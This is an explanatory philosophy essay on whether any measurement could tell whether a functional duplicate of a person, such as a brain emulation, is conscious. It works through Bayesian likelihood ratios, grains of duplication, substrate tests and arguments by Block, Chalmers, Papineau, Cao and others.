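# Can any test distinguish a conscious functional duplicate from a nonconscious one?

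## What is a functional duplicate, and what would count as a test?

A functional duplicate of a person is a system whose parts affect one another in the same pattern as the parts of that person's brain, but are made of something else. The usual example is a brain emulation, a computer model that reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain. Such a system would talk, remember and complain as the person does. Philosophers of mind have argued since at least the early 1980s about whether it would also have experiences and whether anyone could find out.

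This question is about phenomenal consciousness, which means having experiences, so that there is something it is like to be the system. For example, a person feels pain when they stub a toe but feels nothing as their brain regulates their blood pressure. In *The Harder Problem of Consciousness*, Block (2002) distinguishes this sense of "conscious" from a more demanding one. He describes two people in pain, only one of whom is reflecting on the pain. Both have phenomenally conscious pains, because both are hurting. A test for phenomenal consciousness is therefore different from a test for self-awareness or intelligence.

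### Functional organization

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) defines the pattern two systems can share as a functional organization. Specifying one means listing a number of abstract components, the states each can be in, and the rules connecting them. The rules state how each component's next state depends on the present states of all the components and on outside inputs, and how the system's outputs depend on those states. The list does not specify what the components are made of. A physical system realizes the organization when it can be divided into physical parts whose causal relations match the list.

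A toy system shows how this works. It has a button, a lamp and three components, A, B and C, each of which is either on or off. It runs in steps, under three rules:

- A is on at the next step if someone is pressing the button now.
- B is on at the next step if A or B is on now.
- C is on at the next step if A and B are both on now.

The lamp shines whenever C is on. Suppose all three components are initially off and someone presses the button briefly at steps 1 and 4.

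| Step | Button | A | B | C (lamp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pressed | off | off | off |
| 2 | – | on | off | off |
| 3 | – | off | on | off |
| 4 | pressed | off | on | off |
| 5 | – | on | on | off |
| 6 | – | off | on | on |
| 7 | – | off | on | off |

B acts as a memory because it stays on once it comes on. The device therefore ignores the first press and lights the lamp two steps after every later one. An engineer could build it from transistors, with a high voltage counting as "on", or from pipes and valves, with flowing water counting as "on". Both versions would have the same table, so each would be a functional duplicate of the other. Block uses a larger version of this pair. His two computers are computationally identical, but one is electronic and the other is hydraulic, with fluid doing the job of electricity.

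Chalmers adds that two systems count as duplicates at a given moment only if their components are in corresponding states at that moment. Otherwise a person's sleeping twin might count as a duplicate of the waking person, even though the two do not have the same experiences. In the toy case, a water device that has received its first press is not a duplicate of an electronic device that has not yet been pressed.

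The definition puts few limits on materials. Block suggested in 1980 that the population of China, suitably organized, could realize the functional organization of a brain, and the philosopher John Searle proposed water pipes and wind machines. Both found it hard to believe that such a system would be conscious. Chalmers replies that it would be just as hard to believe that a hundred billion neurons could be conscious if we did not already know that brains are. His reply gives a good reason to distrust a verdict based only on how odd the material seems, though it does not show that the population of China would have experiences.

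### Four kinds of duplicate

Any complicated system has many functional organizations, because one can divide it into a few large parts or many small ones. At a very coarse level, Chalmers notes, the two hemispheres of the brain form a two-component system. The level of detail in the description is its grain, and "functional duplicate" is incomplete without a stated grain. Four kinds of duplicate matter here.

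A behavioral duplicate responds to every input as the person would, whatever its internal structure. A device that counted button presses and lit the lamp two steps after each press beyond the first would be a behavioral duplicate of the toy system without containing anything that corresponds to A, B or C. *The digital sphinx* (Tuthill, 2026) describes a partial example, a virtual fly body connected to the wiring diagram of a roundworm's nervous system. An artificial neural network, trained for the task, turns the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walks very much like a fly, although no part of it reproduces a fly's nervous system.

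*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) draws the same contrast between simulation and emulation. A simulation matches a system's outputs without necessarily reproducing its internal dynamics, while an emulation implements those dynamics at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, it would most likely make one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it had none. The diary model is therefore not even a behavioral duplicate, because it fails on questions the diary doesn't cover.

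The next kind matches a person in common-sense psychology, meaning the causal relations among mental states, inputs and outputs that ordinary people know about, such as pain making people moan. Block calls such a system a "superficial functional isomorph" and offers Commander Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, as an illustration. A psychology experiment could still distinguish a system that matches people only in this respect from a person. For example, the smallest change in a stimulus that a person can notice grows as the stimulus gets stronger, but that law is not part of common-sense psychology, so it need not hold for Data.

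A neuron-level duplicate has a counterpart for every neuron, and each counterpart responds to its inputs just as the neuron would. Chalmers focuses on this level of detail because it is probably fine enough to determine everything a person is disposed to do, although he allows that a coarser level might suffice. He also says that glial cells, the brain's other main cell type, would need counterparts if they turn out to play a significant role. Neuroscientists don't yet know how much detail a faithful copy needs. Zanichelli and colleagues say that it may need to include hormones, gap junctions (direct electrical links between cells) and the diffusion of signaling molecules, among other things. An emulation that left out something important would differ functionally from the person, and a test could detect that difference without revealing anything about experience. The hard version of the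 question therefore assumes a duplicate that leaves out nothing relevant.

Finally, a physical duplicate is an atom-for-atom copy of the person, so it shares both the person's material and their organization at every grain. The philosophical zombie is a physical duplicate that has no experiences. If one existed, no physical examination could expose it, because every measurement would match the original person's. By contrast, a neuron-level duplicate in silicon shares the brain's organization but differs in chemistry and structure, so an investigator could still examine those differences after exhausting the functional ones. Readers can miss this distinction because Block also uses "zombie" for a nonconscious functional isomorph, which need not be a physical copy of anyone.

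### The state of brain emulation

Nobody has built a neuron-level duplicate of a human being, and as of late 2026 nobody is close. Researchers have made the most progress with the fruit fly. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2024 model of more than 127,000 fly neurons that was right on 91 percent of 164 experimental predictions, mostly about feeding and grooming. Philip Shiu, the model's lead author, also co-wrote their report. The model gives its neurons no baseline activity, omits gap junctions and scales the strength of every synapse by one global number. In September 2026 Google and the Janelia research campus released a full wiring diagram, or connectome, of a male fly's central nervous system. It has over 166,000 neurons, which makes it the largest brain map so far by neuron count, according to Januszewski and Jain (2026) in *A connectomics milestone*. An emulation needs more than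 a connectome, which gives the number of synapses between two neurons but not their exact strength, their delays or the electrical properties of the cells. Mineault (2026) explains this in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and concludes that "we have not uploaded flies". A startup, Eon Systems, says it has run a whole fly brain emulation in a simulated body, but it had not released the part that joins brain to body when The Decoder published *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly half a million times as many as the male fly map. The largest piece of it imaged at the level of synapses is about one cubic millimeter, or 0.00007 percent of the whole. Researchers have run simulations with 86 billion model neurons, but they estimated the connections from brain scans instead of copying a person's synapses. The Allen Institute's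 *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a human emulation as "likely a few decades away".

### Which kind of possibility matters

No human duplicate exists, so the discussion has to ask what is possible, and "possible" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. Something is logically possible if its description contains no contradiction, and empirically possible if the actual laws of nature allow it to exist. Chalmers points out that a world without relativity is intelligible, but that this is no evidence against Einstein. Similarly, many philosophers think a zombie is logically possible while accepting that any physical replica of a conscious person would in fact be conscious.

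The question about tests concerns the laws of nature. Someone deciding how to treat an emulation wants to know whether that machine has experiences, and knowing that a machine without experiences can be described does not help. Chalmers grants that a nonconscious functional duplicate is at least intelligible, but he argues that the actual laws very probably rule it out. His argument uses imagined cases in which chips gradually replace a person's neurons.

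### What counts as a test

Two views bear on whether a functional duplicate would be conscious. Functionalism, as the term is used here, is the view that the right functional organization is enough for consciousness in any substrate (the physical material and processes that realize the organization). The substrate view is that consciousness also requires particular physical or biological properties. Chalmers defends functionalism in this sense. Block leans toward the substrate view, holding that consciousness depends on an organism's biology as well as its information processing.

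A test of a particular duplicate compares two narrower hypotheses, that this duplicate has experiences and that it has none. Functionalism implies that a duplicate that matches a conscious person at the right grain is conscious. The substrate view does not by itself imply that the duplicate lacks consciousness, since silicon might have whatever property consciousness requires. Searle treats it as an empirical question whether a given machine has causal powers equivalent to the brain's.

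A measurement counts as a test if its result is more probable on one of these hypotheses than on the other. The likelihood ratio expresses this as a number:

likelihood ratio = P(result | conscious, same organization) ÷ P(result | not conscious, same organization)

By Bayes' theorem, the odds that the duplicate is conscious after the measurement equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. Suppose an investigator starts at even odds and gets a result that is four times as probable if the duplicate is conscious as if it is not. The odds become four to one, or a probability of 80 percent. A ratio of one quarter would lower the probability to 20 percent, and a ratio of 1 would leave it at 50 percent. A measurement whose possible results all have a ratio of 1 is not a test of consciousness, even if it reveals other things about the system.

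A ratio of 1.1 meets this low standard, though it would hardly justify a confident verdict. Block distinguishes a mere reason for believing something from what he calls a ground of rational belief, which is strong enough to support knowledge. A test could therefore give an investigator only a reason, and leave them far from knowing whether a duplicate is conscious.

The words "same organization" in the formula exclude a great deal of ordinary evidence. A cry of "ouch" is good evidence of pain in everyday life, where the alternatives include recordings and people who are acting. Under both hypotheses about the duplicate, however, the same organization produces the cry. The cry is a report, meaning anything a subject says or signals about its own experience. Reports are one kind of functional measurement, a measurement whose result depends only on the functional organization at the stated grain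 and the system's current state and inputs. The main argument against testing is that every functional measurement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

A substrate test, by contrast, measures physical properties that functional duplicates need not share. In the toy example, reading A, B and C at every step is a functional measurement, and it gives the same table for the transistor device and the water device. Opening the casing is a substrate test, and it identifies the water device immediately because the engineer already knows which of the two runs on water.

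## Why would every functional measurement return the same result?

Suppose an investigator knows that a machine is a functional duplicate of a waking person and wants to find out whether it has experiences. According to the following argument, no functional measurement can help her.

1. The result of a functional measurement depends only on a system's functional organization at the stated grain, its current state and its inputs.
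2. A functional duplicate has the same organization as the person at that grain and is in the corresponding state.
3. A functional duplicate of a person can exist in another material.
4. Nothing the investigator already knows settles whether such a duplicate is conscious.
5. The evidence people ordinarily use to judge whether someone is conscious, such as speech, behavior and patterns of brain activity, consists of functional measurements.
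6. The duplicate has the same organization, state and inputs whether or not it is conscious. Every functional measurement of it therefore has the same result either way, and so has a likelihood ratio of 1.
7. None of the ordinary evidence is therefore a test of whether the duplicate is conscious.

Premises 1 and 2 are true by definition. Line 6 follows from them because the two hypotheses describe the same machine and differ only over whether it has experiences. Line 7 follows from lines 5 and 6. If some components behave randomly, as neurons partly do, the organization fixes the probability of each result instead of the result itself, but that probability is still the same on both hypotheses.

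Anyone who rejects the conclusion therefore has to dispute premise 3, 4 or 5. Premise 3 is an empirical claim, and several philosophers think it is false. Chalmers attacks premise 4 with his neuron-replacement argument. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that this argument aims to rule out duplicates that differ from the original in whether they are conscious at all. If it succeeds, the investigator can infer consciousness from the organization alone, without a test. Premise 5 is plausible for speech and behavior but less secure for brain recordings, because an electrode responds to the physical brain as well as to its organization.

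### The silicon doppelganger

Suppose neuroscientists find a strictly physical property P that human brains have whenever people say they are in pain and lack whenever people deny it. Papineau, in *Could There Be A Science of Consciousness?*, points out that they will have found other properties along with it. One is a structural property S, which consists in having some level of causal organization that P ensures, whatever materials realize it. P and S always occur together in humans, so the human evidence fits both.

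To separate S from P, the neuroscientists need a case where one occurs without the other. Because P ensures S, they can only have S without P. Papineau imagines such a case with a "silicon doppelganger", which shares our structure in detail but has a chemistry based on silicon instead of carbon. If someone pricks it with a pin, S occurs and P does not. The doppelganger is therefore in pain if pain is S, but not if pain is P.

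Asking the doppelganger whether it is in pain would not settle the question because, as Papineau writes, "we know beforehand what the doppelganger will say". It has the same structure as a person, so it will say "I am in pain" when someone pricks it. It will say this whether pain is S and the words are a true report, or pain is P and the words mean something else. To accept or dismiss the words, the investigator would already have to know whether pain is S or P, which is what she was trying to find out.

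Papineau's second example shows that the same problem can arise in a human being, not just in an artificial doppelganger. A person suffers brain damage, and surgeons replace the damaged pain mechanisms with a silicon prosthesis that has the same structure. Asking the patient whether a pinprick hurts is just as useless as asking the doppelganger, because the prosthesis ensures that the patient will say yes. The problem arises wherever S occurs without P, even if only in one part of one brain.

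There are also many candidates for S. Papineau notes that we can describe people physiologically, neuronally or computationally, and that each level probably has its own structural property that goes with pain. Each level has its own doppelganger, which shares a person's structure at that level but may differ below it.

Papineau is a materialist, and both of his candidates for pain are material properties, so his case doesn't require experience to be nonphysical. He also argues that the question about the doppelganger has no definite answer, but his point about what the doppelganger says doesn't depend on that claim.

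### A test that is 99 percent accurate

Even a test that is very accurate for human patients would not avoid the problem. Suppose a hospital uses a functional measurement to test for consciousness, and the result is positive for 99 percent of conscious people and only 1 percent of unconscious people, such as patients under deep anesthesia. For a human patient, a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.99 ÷ 0.01, or 99, so a doctor who started at even odds would end up 99 percent confident that the patient was conscious.

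The investigator applies the same test to a duplicate of a waking person. She expects a positive result with probability 0.99, because 1 percent of conscious people test negative and she doesn't know whether that person is one of them. The probability is the same if the duplicate has no experiences, because its organization and state would be the same.

| | Human patient | Duplicate of a waking person |
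|---|---|---|
| Probability of a positive result if conscious | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probability of a positive result if not conscious | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Likelihood ratio of a positive result | 99 | 1 |
| Probability of consciousness before the test | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Probability of consciousness after a positive result | 0.99 | 0.5 |

The last figure comes from Bayes' theorem:

P(conscious | positive) = (0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99) = 0.5

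A negative result has a ratio of 0.01 ÷ 0.01, which is also 1. The columns differ because of the second row, where the figure of 0.01 comes from anesthetized people. Their brains are in a different functional state from those of waking people, and the test detects that difference. A nonconscious duplicate of a waking person would be in the same functional state as that person, so the test would have no difference to detect. A more accurate test wouldn't help, because even one that made no errors on humans would return a positive result for the duplicate with probability 1, whether or not the duplicate was conscious.

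The calculation does not support the view that the duplicate lacks consciousness, because a ratio of 1 leaves any starting probability unchanged, whether it is 0.5 or 0.9. Block holds that functional equivalence to us is a reason to attribute consciousness to a system, although further discoveries could cancel that reason. An investigator who agrees can start well above 0.5 once she learns that the machine is a duplicate. That starting probability already takes the machine's behavior into account, so she cannot count the same evidence again each time the machine does what a duplicate must do.

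Anyone who thinks the duplicate is not conscious needs a separate argument, and the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel thinks the burden of proof is on them. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* he considers two systems that both learn flexibly, use sophisticated language, cooperate and plan for the long term. If only one of them is conscious, then consciousness is not the important psychological property one might have expected. He accepts that this is possible but doesn't find it the most natural conclusion. His argument is a reason to start with a higher probability that the duplicate is conscious, but it is based on reflection about what consciousness is for, not on a measurement.

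### Reports, reaction times, damage and brain signals

Premise 5 covers a wide range of evidence, and it is worth checking the main kinds separately.

The duplicate will give the same verbal reports as the person, even in answer to subtler questions than "does it hurt?" If the person would hesitate and say that the taste of coffee is hard to put into words, so will the duplicate. If the person is puzzled about how a brain could have experiences, the duplicate will make the same puzzled remarks. Discussing neural replacement, *AI and Consciousness* (Schwitzgebel, 2026) says that the causal processes leading up to the reports guarantee the same reports whether or not consciousness is present.

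Whether duplicates must have the same reaction times depends on whether the stated grain includes timing. The toy device's rules don't specify how long a step takes, so the transistor version might complete one in a microsecond and the water version in a second, and they would still be duplicates. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, complains that functionalists have tended to ignore time in this way, as if a mind were like Microsoft Word, which runs faster on some machines than on others.

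Suppose a person presses a button 250 milliseconds after hearing a tone. An emulation that runs a thousand times slower than the brain would take 250 milliseconds of emulated time, but 250 seconds of real time. The emulated time is a functional measurement and has to match. The real time has to match only if the functional organization specifies real durations. If it doesn't, the delay shows how fast the hardware is, and the investigator would expect the same delay whether or not the hardware had experiences.

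**Responses to damage.** A duplicate that matches a person's behavior will pull its hand away from a flame and protect the hand afterward. Damage to the brain itself reveals more, because it shows how the internal parts depend on one another. If someone jams component B of the toy device in the "off" position, C never comes on, because it needs both A and B, and the lamp stays dark in both versions. Similarly, if losing certain neurons would make a person blind, disabling their counterparts will make a neuron-level duplicate bump into furniture and say that it can't see.

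This only works if the investigator describes the damage at the stated grain, as the loss of particular components. Throwing a bucket of water over the toy device might ruin the transistor version and leave the pipes unharmed. An anesthetic gas acts on brain molecules that a silicon machine doesn't contain. An emulation could reproduce the drug's effects if its operators changed the right variables, but releasing the real gas into the computer room would be a substrate test.

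An electroencephalogram, or EEG, uses electrodes on the scalp to record the combined electrical activity of many neurons. If an emulation tracks the relevant currents, researchers can calculate what an EEG of the original brain would have shown. The calculated trace is a functional measurement that uses only the emulated variables, so it would show the same rhythms whether or not the emulation had experiences. An emulation that recorded only spikes, the brief electrical pulses neurons send to one another, might not contain enough information for the calculation because, as Godfrey-Smith notes, EEG rhythms owe more to ion movements too weak to set off a spike than to spikes themselves.

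Real electrodes attached to the computer would record the electrical activity of its chips, not the calculated EEG. This difference matters to Godfrey-Smith because he thinks that brain-wide electrical rhythms may be part of the basis of experience and that an artificial system would need something physically like them. On his view, the calculated EEG describes rhythms that the machine lacks, while a functionalist would say that the machine has everything it needs. Both expect the same calculated trace, so it cannot settle their disagreement.

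### What may differ at each grain

How finely the duplicate matches the person determines which measurements have to agree. The table adds one grain to those in the previous section, at which the duplicate also reproduces the working parts of each neuron. The third column lists differences in organization that are too fine for the stated grain to capture. The last column lists physical differences that could remain even if the organization matched.

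| Kind of duplicate | Must agree | Finer organization that may differ | Substrate tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioral | Reports, choices, errors and visible reactions to injury | Internal activity and the effects of damaging internal parts | Heat, chemistry, real electromagnetic fields |
| Common-sense psychology | Everyday patterns, such as moaning when in pain | Laboratory findings, such as the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus | Heat, chemistry, real electromagnetic fields |
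| Neuron-level | Behavior, the activity of each neuron, the effects of disabling neurons and any signals calculated from these | Processes inside neurons that leave their responses unchanged | Heat, chemistry, real electromagnetic fields |
| Parts of neurons | All of the above, plus the activity of each modeled part, such as an ion channel | Anything finer than the modeled parts | Heat, chemistry, real electromagnetic fields |
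| Physical | Every measurement | Nothing | None |

The rows depend on the grain being fine enough to determine everything in the second column. If a neuron-level description left out something that affects speech, for example, the duplicate's speech could differ from the original's.

Whether a measurement must give the same result for a duplicate and the person depends on how much detail the duplicate copies. Tracing the internal connections of a behavioral duplicate could reveal a difference from the person. In a neuron-level duplicate, tracing them would have to give the same result as in the person, since the connections are part of what it copies.

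### Same effects, same causes

One objection appeals to everyday causal reasoning. Pain makes people cry out, and the duplicate cries out in the same way and in the same circumstances, so it seems reasonable to conclude that pain makes it cry out too. Rejecting this conclusion seems to imply that pain has no effect on what people do, since the crying would happen without it. Few people want to accept that view, which philosophers call epiphenomenalism.

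Block answers by comparing two computers, one electronic and one hydraulic. The fluid in the hydraulic computer helps cause its outputs, and the computer would stop if someone drained it. The electronic computer gives the same outputs, but this doesn't show that it also contains fluid or that the fluid in the hydraulic computer does nothing. In the same way, pain could make a person cry out while something unfelt makes the duplicate cry out.

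Block's reply defeats the objection as stated, because it shows that two systems can produce the same effects through different causes. But it doesn't show that pain resembles the fluid rather than the computation both computers perform. The duplicate has pain if pain is like the computation, but may lack it if pain is like the fluid. This is again Papineau's choice between S and P, and identical outputs don't help us make it.

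A defender of the objection could make the stronger claim that only experience can have the effects that pain has. If that were true, a nonconscious duplicate would be impossible and premise 4 would be false. But the matching behavior isn't evidence for this claim. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Are Weird Aliens Conscious?*, gives two reasons to doubt a similar argument, that consciousness best explains sophisticated behavior in aliens. First, people do many complicated things without conscious control, such as keeping their balance while walking. Second, a skeptic who denies that the behavior requires consciousness will also deny that consciousness best explains it, unless someone can first say what separates conscious from unconscious processing in every kind of system.

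### Could silicon ever be a strict duplicate?

Another objection targets premise 3. Cao (2022) argues in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism* that what a thing does limits what it can be made of, and that the limits are tight for the brain. In her example, the brain's grayish-pink color has no function, but there is probably no collection of materials that looks green and can also do everything brain tissue does. If so, the laws of nature rule out a green functional duplicate even though color is irrelevant to function.

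Schwitzgebel summarizes the biological details that make Cao's case persuasive. A neuron's membrane contains tens of thousands of ion channels, which vary in their features and their sensitivity to chemicals. The timing of signals depends on the lengths of the neuron's branches. Nitric oxide diffuses straight through cell membranes and acts on structures inside. Blood flow and glial cells also affect what neurons do, and many changes build up inside a cell without causing an immediate spike. Cao counts these internal changes as part of a neuron's output because they alter its later responses. Schwitzgebel concludes that a device able to match all of this would probably have to be another biological neuron.

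These details create different problems for different kinds of duplicate. A chip implanted among living neurons would have to release real nitric oxide and respond to it. A complete emulation could instead represent the concentration of nitric oxide as a number and calculate how it spreads. Cao worries about how much computation an emulation would need. She points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of computation, and that these demands may add up until some simulations are physically impossible in the time and space available.

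Block has raised similar doubts. In a passage that Godfrey-Smith quotes, he says that slow chemical diffusion and the movement of molecules through gap junctions may be difficult or impossible to simulate in real time in a small space. He then assumes for the sake of argument that the duplicate is possible.

Godfrey-Smith doubts that the idea of a perfect functional duplicate makes sense. A process might take a millisecond longer in silicon, a few more ions might cross a membrane, or an arm might rise a millimeter higher. He sees no point at which such differences stop counting as functional, so he thinks two systems can be functionally similar only to some degree.

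When Godfrey-Smith presented the paper as a talk, Chalmers replied that biological neurons are noisy. A neuron never performs an operation in exactly the same way twice, so its outputs fall within a range. A silicon neuron whose outputs stay within that range does as well as the original reliably can. Godfrey-Smith answers that this compares only single operations. Neurons also change through their own activity, and the effects of small differences add up over time.

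Godfrey-Smith's objection is a good reason to state a tolerance as well as a grain. Premise 3 might be true of a duplicate that matches the timing of every spike to within a few milliseconds, and false of one that matches every ion channel. If he and Cao are right, any silicon system that engineers build will be an imperfect duplicate, and good instruments will detect differences between it and the person.

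A test can show that a duplicate differs from the person without showing that it lacks experience. Suppose a silicon emulation has no nitric oxide signaling, and its neurons fire two milliseconds late on average. An investigator measures the delay precisely. She already knows how the machine works, so she expects the delay equally whether or not the machine is conscious, and the likelihood ratio is again 1. Line 6 of the argument requires only that both hypotheses concern a machine with the same organization, so it still applies when that organization differs from the person's.

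The investigator needs a theory to get from the missing nitric oxide to a conclusion about experience. Suppose she gives 20 percent credence to the theory that consciousness requires nitric oxide signaling, and 80 percent to the theory that the rest of the machine's organization is enough. She should then think it 80 percent likely that the machine is conscious. A colleague with the opposite credences should think it 20 percent likely. They agree about every measurement, and they could not find out which theory is correct by taking more measurements of the machine's signals.

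Cao says that her objection is compatible with the view that systems with the same organization have the same mental states. Godfrey-Smith says that his criticism leaves us free to believe that the material matters, but doesn't show that it does. He thinks experience depends on brain-wide electrical rhythms combined with the network of connections between neurons. Block has suggested that the constant alternation between electrical and chemical signaling might matter instead. A machine with real electrical rhythms but no chemical signaling would have the feature that Godfrey-Smith considers important but lack the one that Block has suggested.

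Even a large functional difference might mean that the machine has different experiences rather than none. In *Substrate Flexibility and the Copernican Principle of Consciousness*, Pober and Schwitzgebel accept that exact duplication of human cognition, and so presumably of humanlike consciousness, is unlikely in another material. They argue that this leaves open whether a system in that material could be conscious in some less human way. Godfrey-Smith makes a related point about small differences in timing. If a process underlying an experience lasts a millisecond longer in the machine, the experience is slightly different too.

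## Does the same argument make other people's consciousness unknowable?

The argument about duplicates may also imply that we can't know whether other people are conscious. Nobody has observed another person's experience. You can hear your neighbor complain of a toothache, watch her hold her jaw and look at a scan of her brain, but a being with the same functional organization, in the same state, would produce the same evidence whether or not it felt anything. If that means a duplicate's complaint is no evidence of pain, then your neighbor's complaint seems to be no evidence either.

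The objection even casts doubt on the accuracy figures for the imaginary hospital test. To get those figures, researchers would have to sort patients into the two groups, largely by asking them what they had experienced. If reports are no guide to experience, the figures are as doubtful for humans as for machines.

*Perfect AI Mimicry and the Epistemology of Consciousness* (2025) presents the objection as a dilemma about a machine that behaves exactly as a person would. Our confidence that other people are conscious rests on behavior and interaction, so we must either extend it to the machine or suspend judgment about both. Closer personal contact would not help us tell the two apart, since a perfect mimic would read the situation and express emotion as well as any human.

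The objection is right that the neighbor's reports do not distinguish her from a nonconscious being with the same organization. Both would make the same reports, so the likelihood ratio is 1, as it is for the duplicate. Our confidence that the neighbor is conscious must therefore depend partly on something else, which the duplicate may lack.

### Analogy and the best explanation

Philosophers call this the problem of other minds, and it has two standard answers. Babic and Wilson (2026) set out both in *The Problem of Other AI Minds* before asking whether they work for AI.

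John Stuart Mill gave one answer in 1865, by analogy with himself. I know that feelings cause some of my own behavior. Other people have bodies like mine and behave as I do, so feelings probably cause their behavior too. Their behavior is evidence of feelings only if it plausibly has the same kind of cause as mine. Babic and Wilson point out that it would not have supported Mill's conclusion if he had believed a hidden puppeteer was producing it.

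A neuron-level duplicate behaves like me because its parts affect one another as mine do, so it resembles me in more of the ways the analogy relies on than a recording or a puppet would. But it does not have a body like mine, and I cannot tell by analogy whether feelings accompany the organization or the biology.

The other answer is an inference to the best explanation, which means accepting a hypothesis because it explains the evidence better than its rivals. The main rival is solipsism, the view that only I am conscious. Solipsism needs one explanation for why I talk about pain and a different one for why everybody else does. Babic and Wilson add that such views fit badly with evidence linking particular brain processes to experience, and with the idea that natural selection favored consciousness.

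Someone who doubts that the duplicate is conscious has a much better explanation than a solipsist has for doubting that a neighbor is. The doubter can say that the duplicate talks about pain because engineers copied the organization of someone who talked about pain, and that it feels none because it lacks the necessary biology. A functionalist will think this explanation is false, but it is based on a real physical difference between the duplicate and us. The solipsist can't point to a comparable difference between himself and his neighbor.

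### Why Papineau trusts human reports

Papineau relies on this physical difference. He starts from the claim that physics is causally complete, meaning that explaining physical effects requires nothing outside the physical world. If experiences were something beyond the physical, they would have no effect on what people do. He thinks it is simpler to suppose that physical properties determine conscious ones. If so, beings that share the relevant physical properties will share experiences, and there is good evidence that normal humans share those properties.

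He applies this to the old worry that grass might look to you the way ripe tomatoes look to me. The idea contains no contradiction, but we have empirical reason to reject it because our brains respond to tomatoes in physically similar ways. The argument uses physical similarity to justify trusting what people say about their experience, so it does not require us to treat their words as proof. Even someone who rejects materialism could accept the last part of the argument if they think the laws of nature give physically similar brains similar experiences.

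A calculation with invented numbers shows how the neighbor's case differs from the duplicate's. Suppose an investigator takes three hypotheses seriously, and the duplicate lacks whatever biology the second one requires.

| Hypothesis | Her credence | Neighbor conscious? | Silicon duplicate conscious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right organization is enough | 0.60 | Yes | Yes |
| Human biology is also needed | 0.39 | Yes | No |
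| Only the investigator is conscious | 0.01 | No | No |
| **Resulting probability of consciousness** | | **0.99** | **0.60** |

The neighbor and the duplicate both say "I am in pain" under all three hypotheses, so hearing the words doesn't change an observer's credences. She is more confident about the neighbor because the first two hypotheses agree that the neighbor is conscious. To be confident about the duplicate, she would have to know which of those two is true.

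Papineau accepts a surprising consequence of his view, that we might not be able to take some other people's reports of pain at face value. Suppose scientists discovered that pain involves somewhat different arrangements of neurons in men and women, although the arrangements perform identical computations and both sexes describe pain in the same way. Women could still take other women's reports of pain at face value, but according to Papineau they could not take men's reports that way, because they could not rule out that pain depends on the arrangement of neurons rather than the computation.

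Few women would start to doubt that men feel pain, and his view doesn't require them to, because they can think a possibility very unlikely without being able to rule it out. A woman who thought there was a 1 percent chance that the difference mattered would still be about 99 percent confident that men feel pain. Any two human brains differ in many small ways, and we have little reason to think that any given difference matters. A silicon machine differs from a human brain in nearly every physical respect that anyone has proposed as necessary for consciousness. Our uncertainty about other people therefore differs in degree from our uncertainty about machines, and the size of the gap depends on which physical properties are relevant. We can trust that a neighbor is conscious without knowing which properties those are, because the neighbor has almost all of them.

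### McLaughlin's babies

The philosopher Brian McLaughlin goes further and argues that physical differences can justify denying consciousness. Block reports that McLaughlin made this argument at a meeting in 2001. McLaughlin thinks behavior like ours is evidence that a being is physically like us inside, and that this physical similarity is our real reason for thinking it conscious. On this view, once we learn that an android is made of something else, its behavior no longer supports thinking it conscious.

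McLaughlin's examples separate function from material. A human baby functions very differently from an adult, yet we are confident that it is conscious because it shares the relevant physical properties. We would have little reason to think that a robot functionally equivalent to the baby was conscious. A paralyzed person with Alzheimer's disease also functions very differently from a healthy adult, but we don't doubt that they have sensations. McLaughlin concludes that material constitution and structure outweigh function, and that we should judge the android not to be conscious if it differs from us in the relevant physical respects.

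Block replies that this conclusion doesn't follow. Consciousness might be the organization that the android shares with us, or it might be a property that a system can have through either human biology or the android's circuits. On either view, the android would have what consciousness requires. Block doubts that anyone could have good grounds for accepting either view, but McLaughlin gives no reason to think that they are false.

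The examples are also weaker against a neuron-level duplicate than against a behavioral one. A newborn does so little that a fairly simple machine might match its behavior, and people who find the example convincing may be imagining that kind of machine. A machine with a working counterpart for each of the baby's neurons would be harder to dismiss. The patient with Alzheimer's disease has lost many abilities, but their surviving brain still has much of the same organization as other people's, so a functionalist can also explain why we think they have sensations. McLaughlin's argument does show that we can't keep using humanlike behavior as evidence of human biology once we know that the biology is absent.

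### Conscious aliens

Schwitzgebel and Pober (2026) argue in *The Copernican Argument for Alien Consciousness; The Mimicry Argument Against Robot Consciousness* that we would have reason to attribute consciousness to intelligent aliens with a very different biology. If they are right, physical similarity is not the only good ground for attributing consciousness. They assume that behaviorally sophisticated beings, meaning those capable of complex goal-seeking, communication and cooperation, evolve at least a thousand times in the observable universe, or about once per billion galaxies.

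Astronomers assume by default that Earth does not have a special position in the universe. Schwitzgebel and Pober extend this assumption to consciousness. If thousands of species build spacecraft and hold conversations but only humans have experiences, we have been inexplicably lucky. This alone doesn't show that most of the other species are conscious, since being among a lucky 10 percent would not be very surprising. So they add that a division between conscious and nonconscious species should correspond to some striking difference between them. Without evidence of such a difference, we should assume that a behaviorally sophisticated alien is conscious.

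A critic could reply that luck is irrelevant, because only conscious beings can notice that they are conscious, and all of them would be able to do so however rare they were. Schwitzgebel and Pober discuss a version of this problem. They accept that comparing ourselves only with conscious observers would give no evidence about whether other species are conscious, so they compare us with everything that behaves like an observer. That choice is open to dispute, but their point about simplicity is more secure, because a theory that makes Earth's biology the exception still needs an account of what is special about that biology.

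In a draft that builds on this argument, Pober and Schwitzgebel reason that sophisticated species probably have substantially different substrates and that some of those species are conscious. If so, consciousness does not require human biology. Anyone who accepts this should be less confident in the more restrictive substrate views, but still wouldn't know whether silicon chips can support consciousness.

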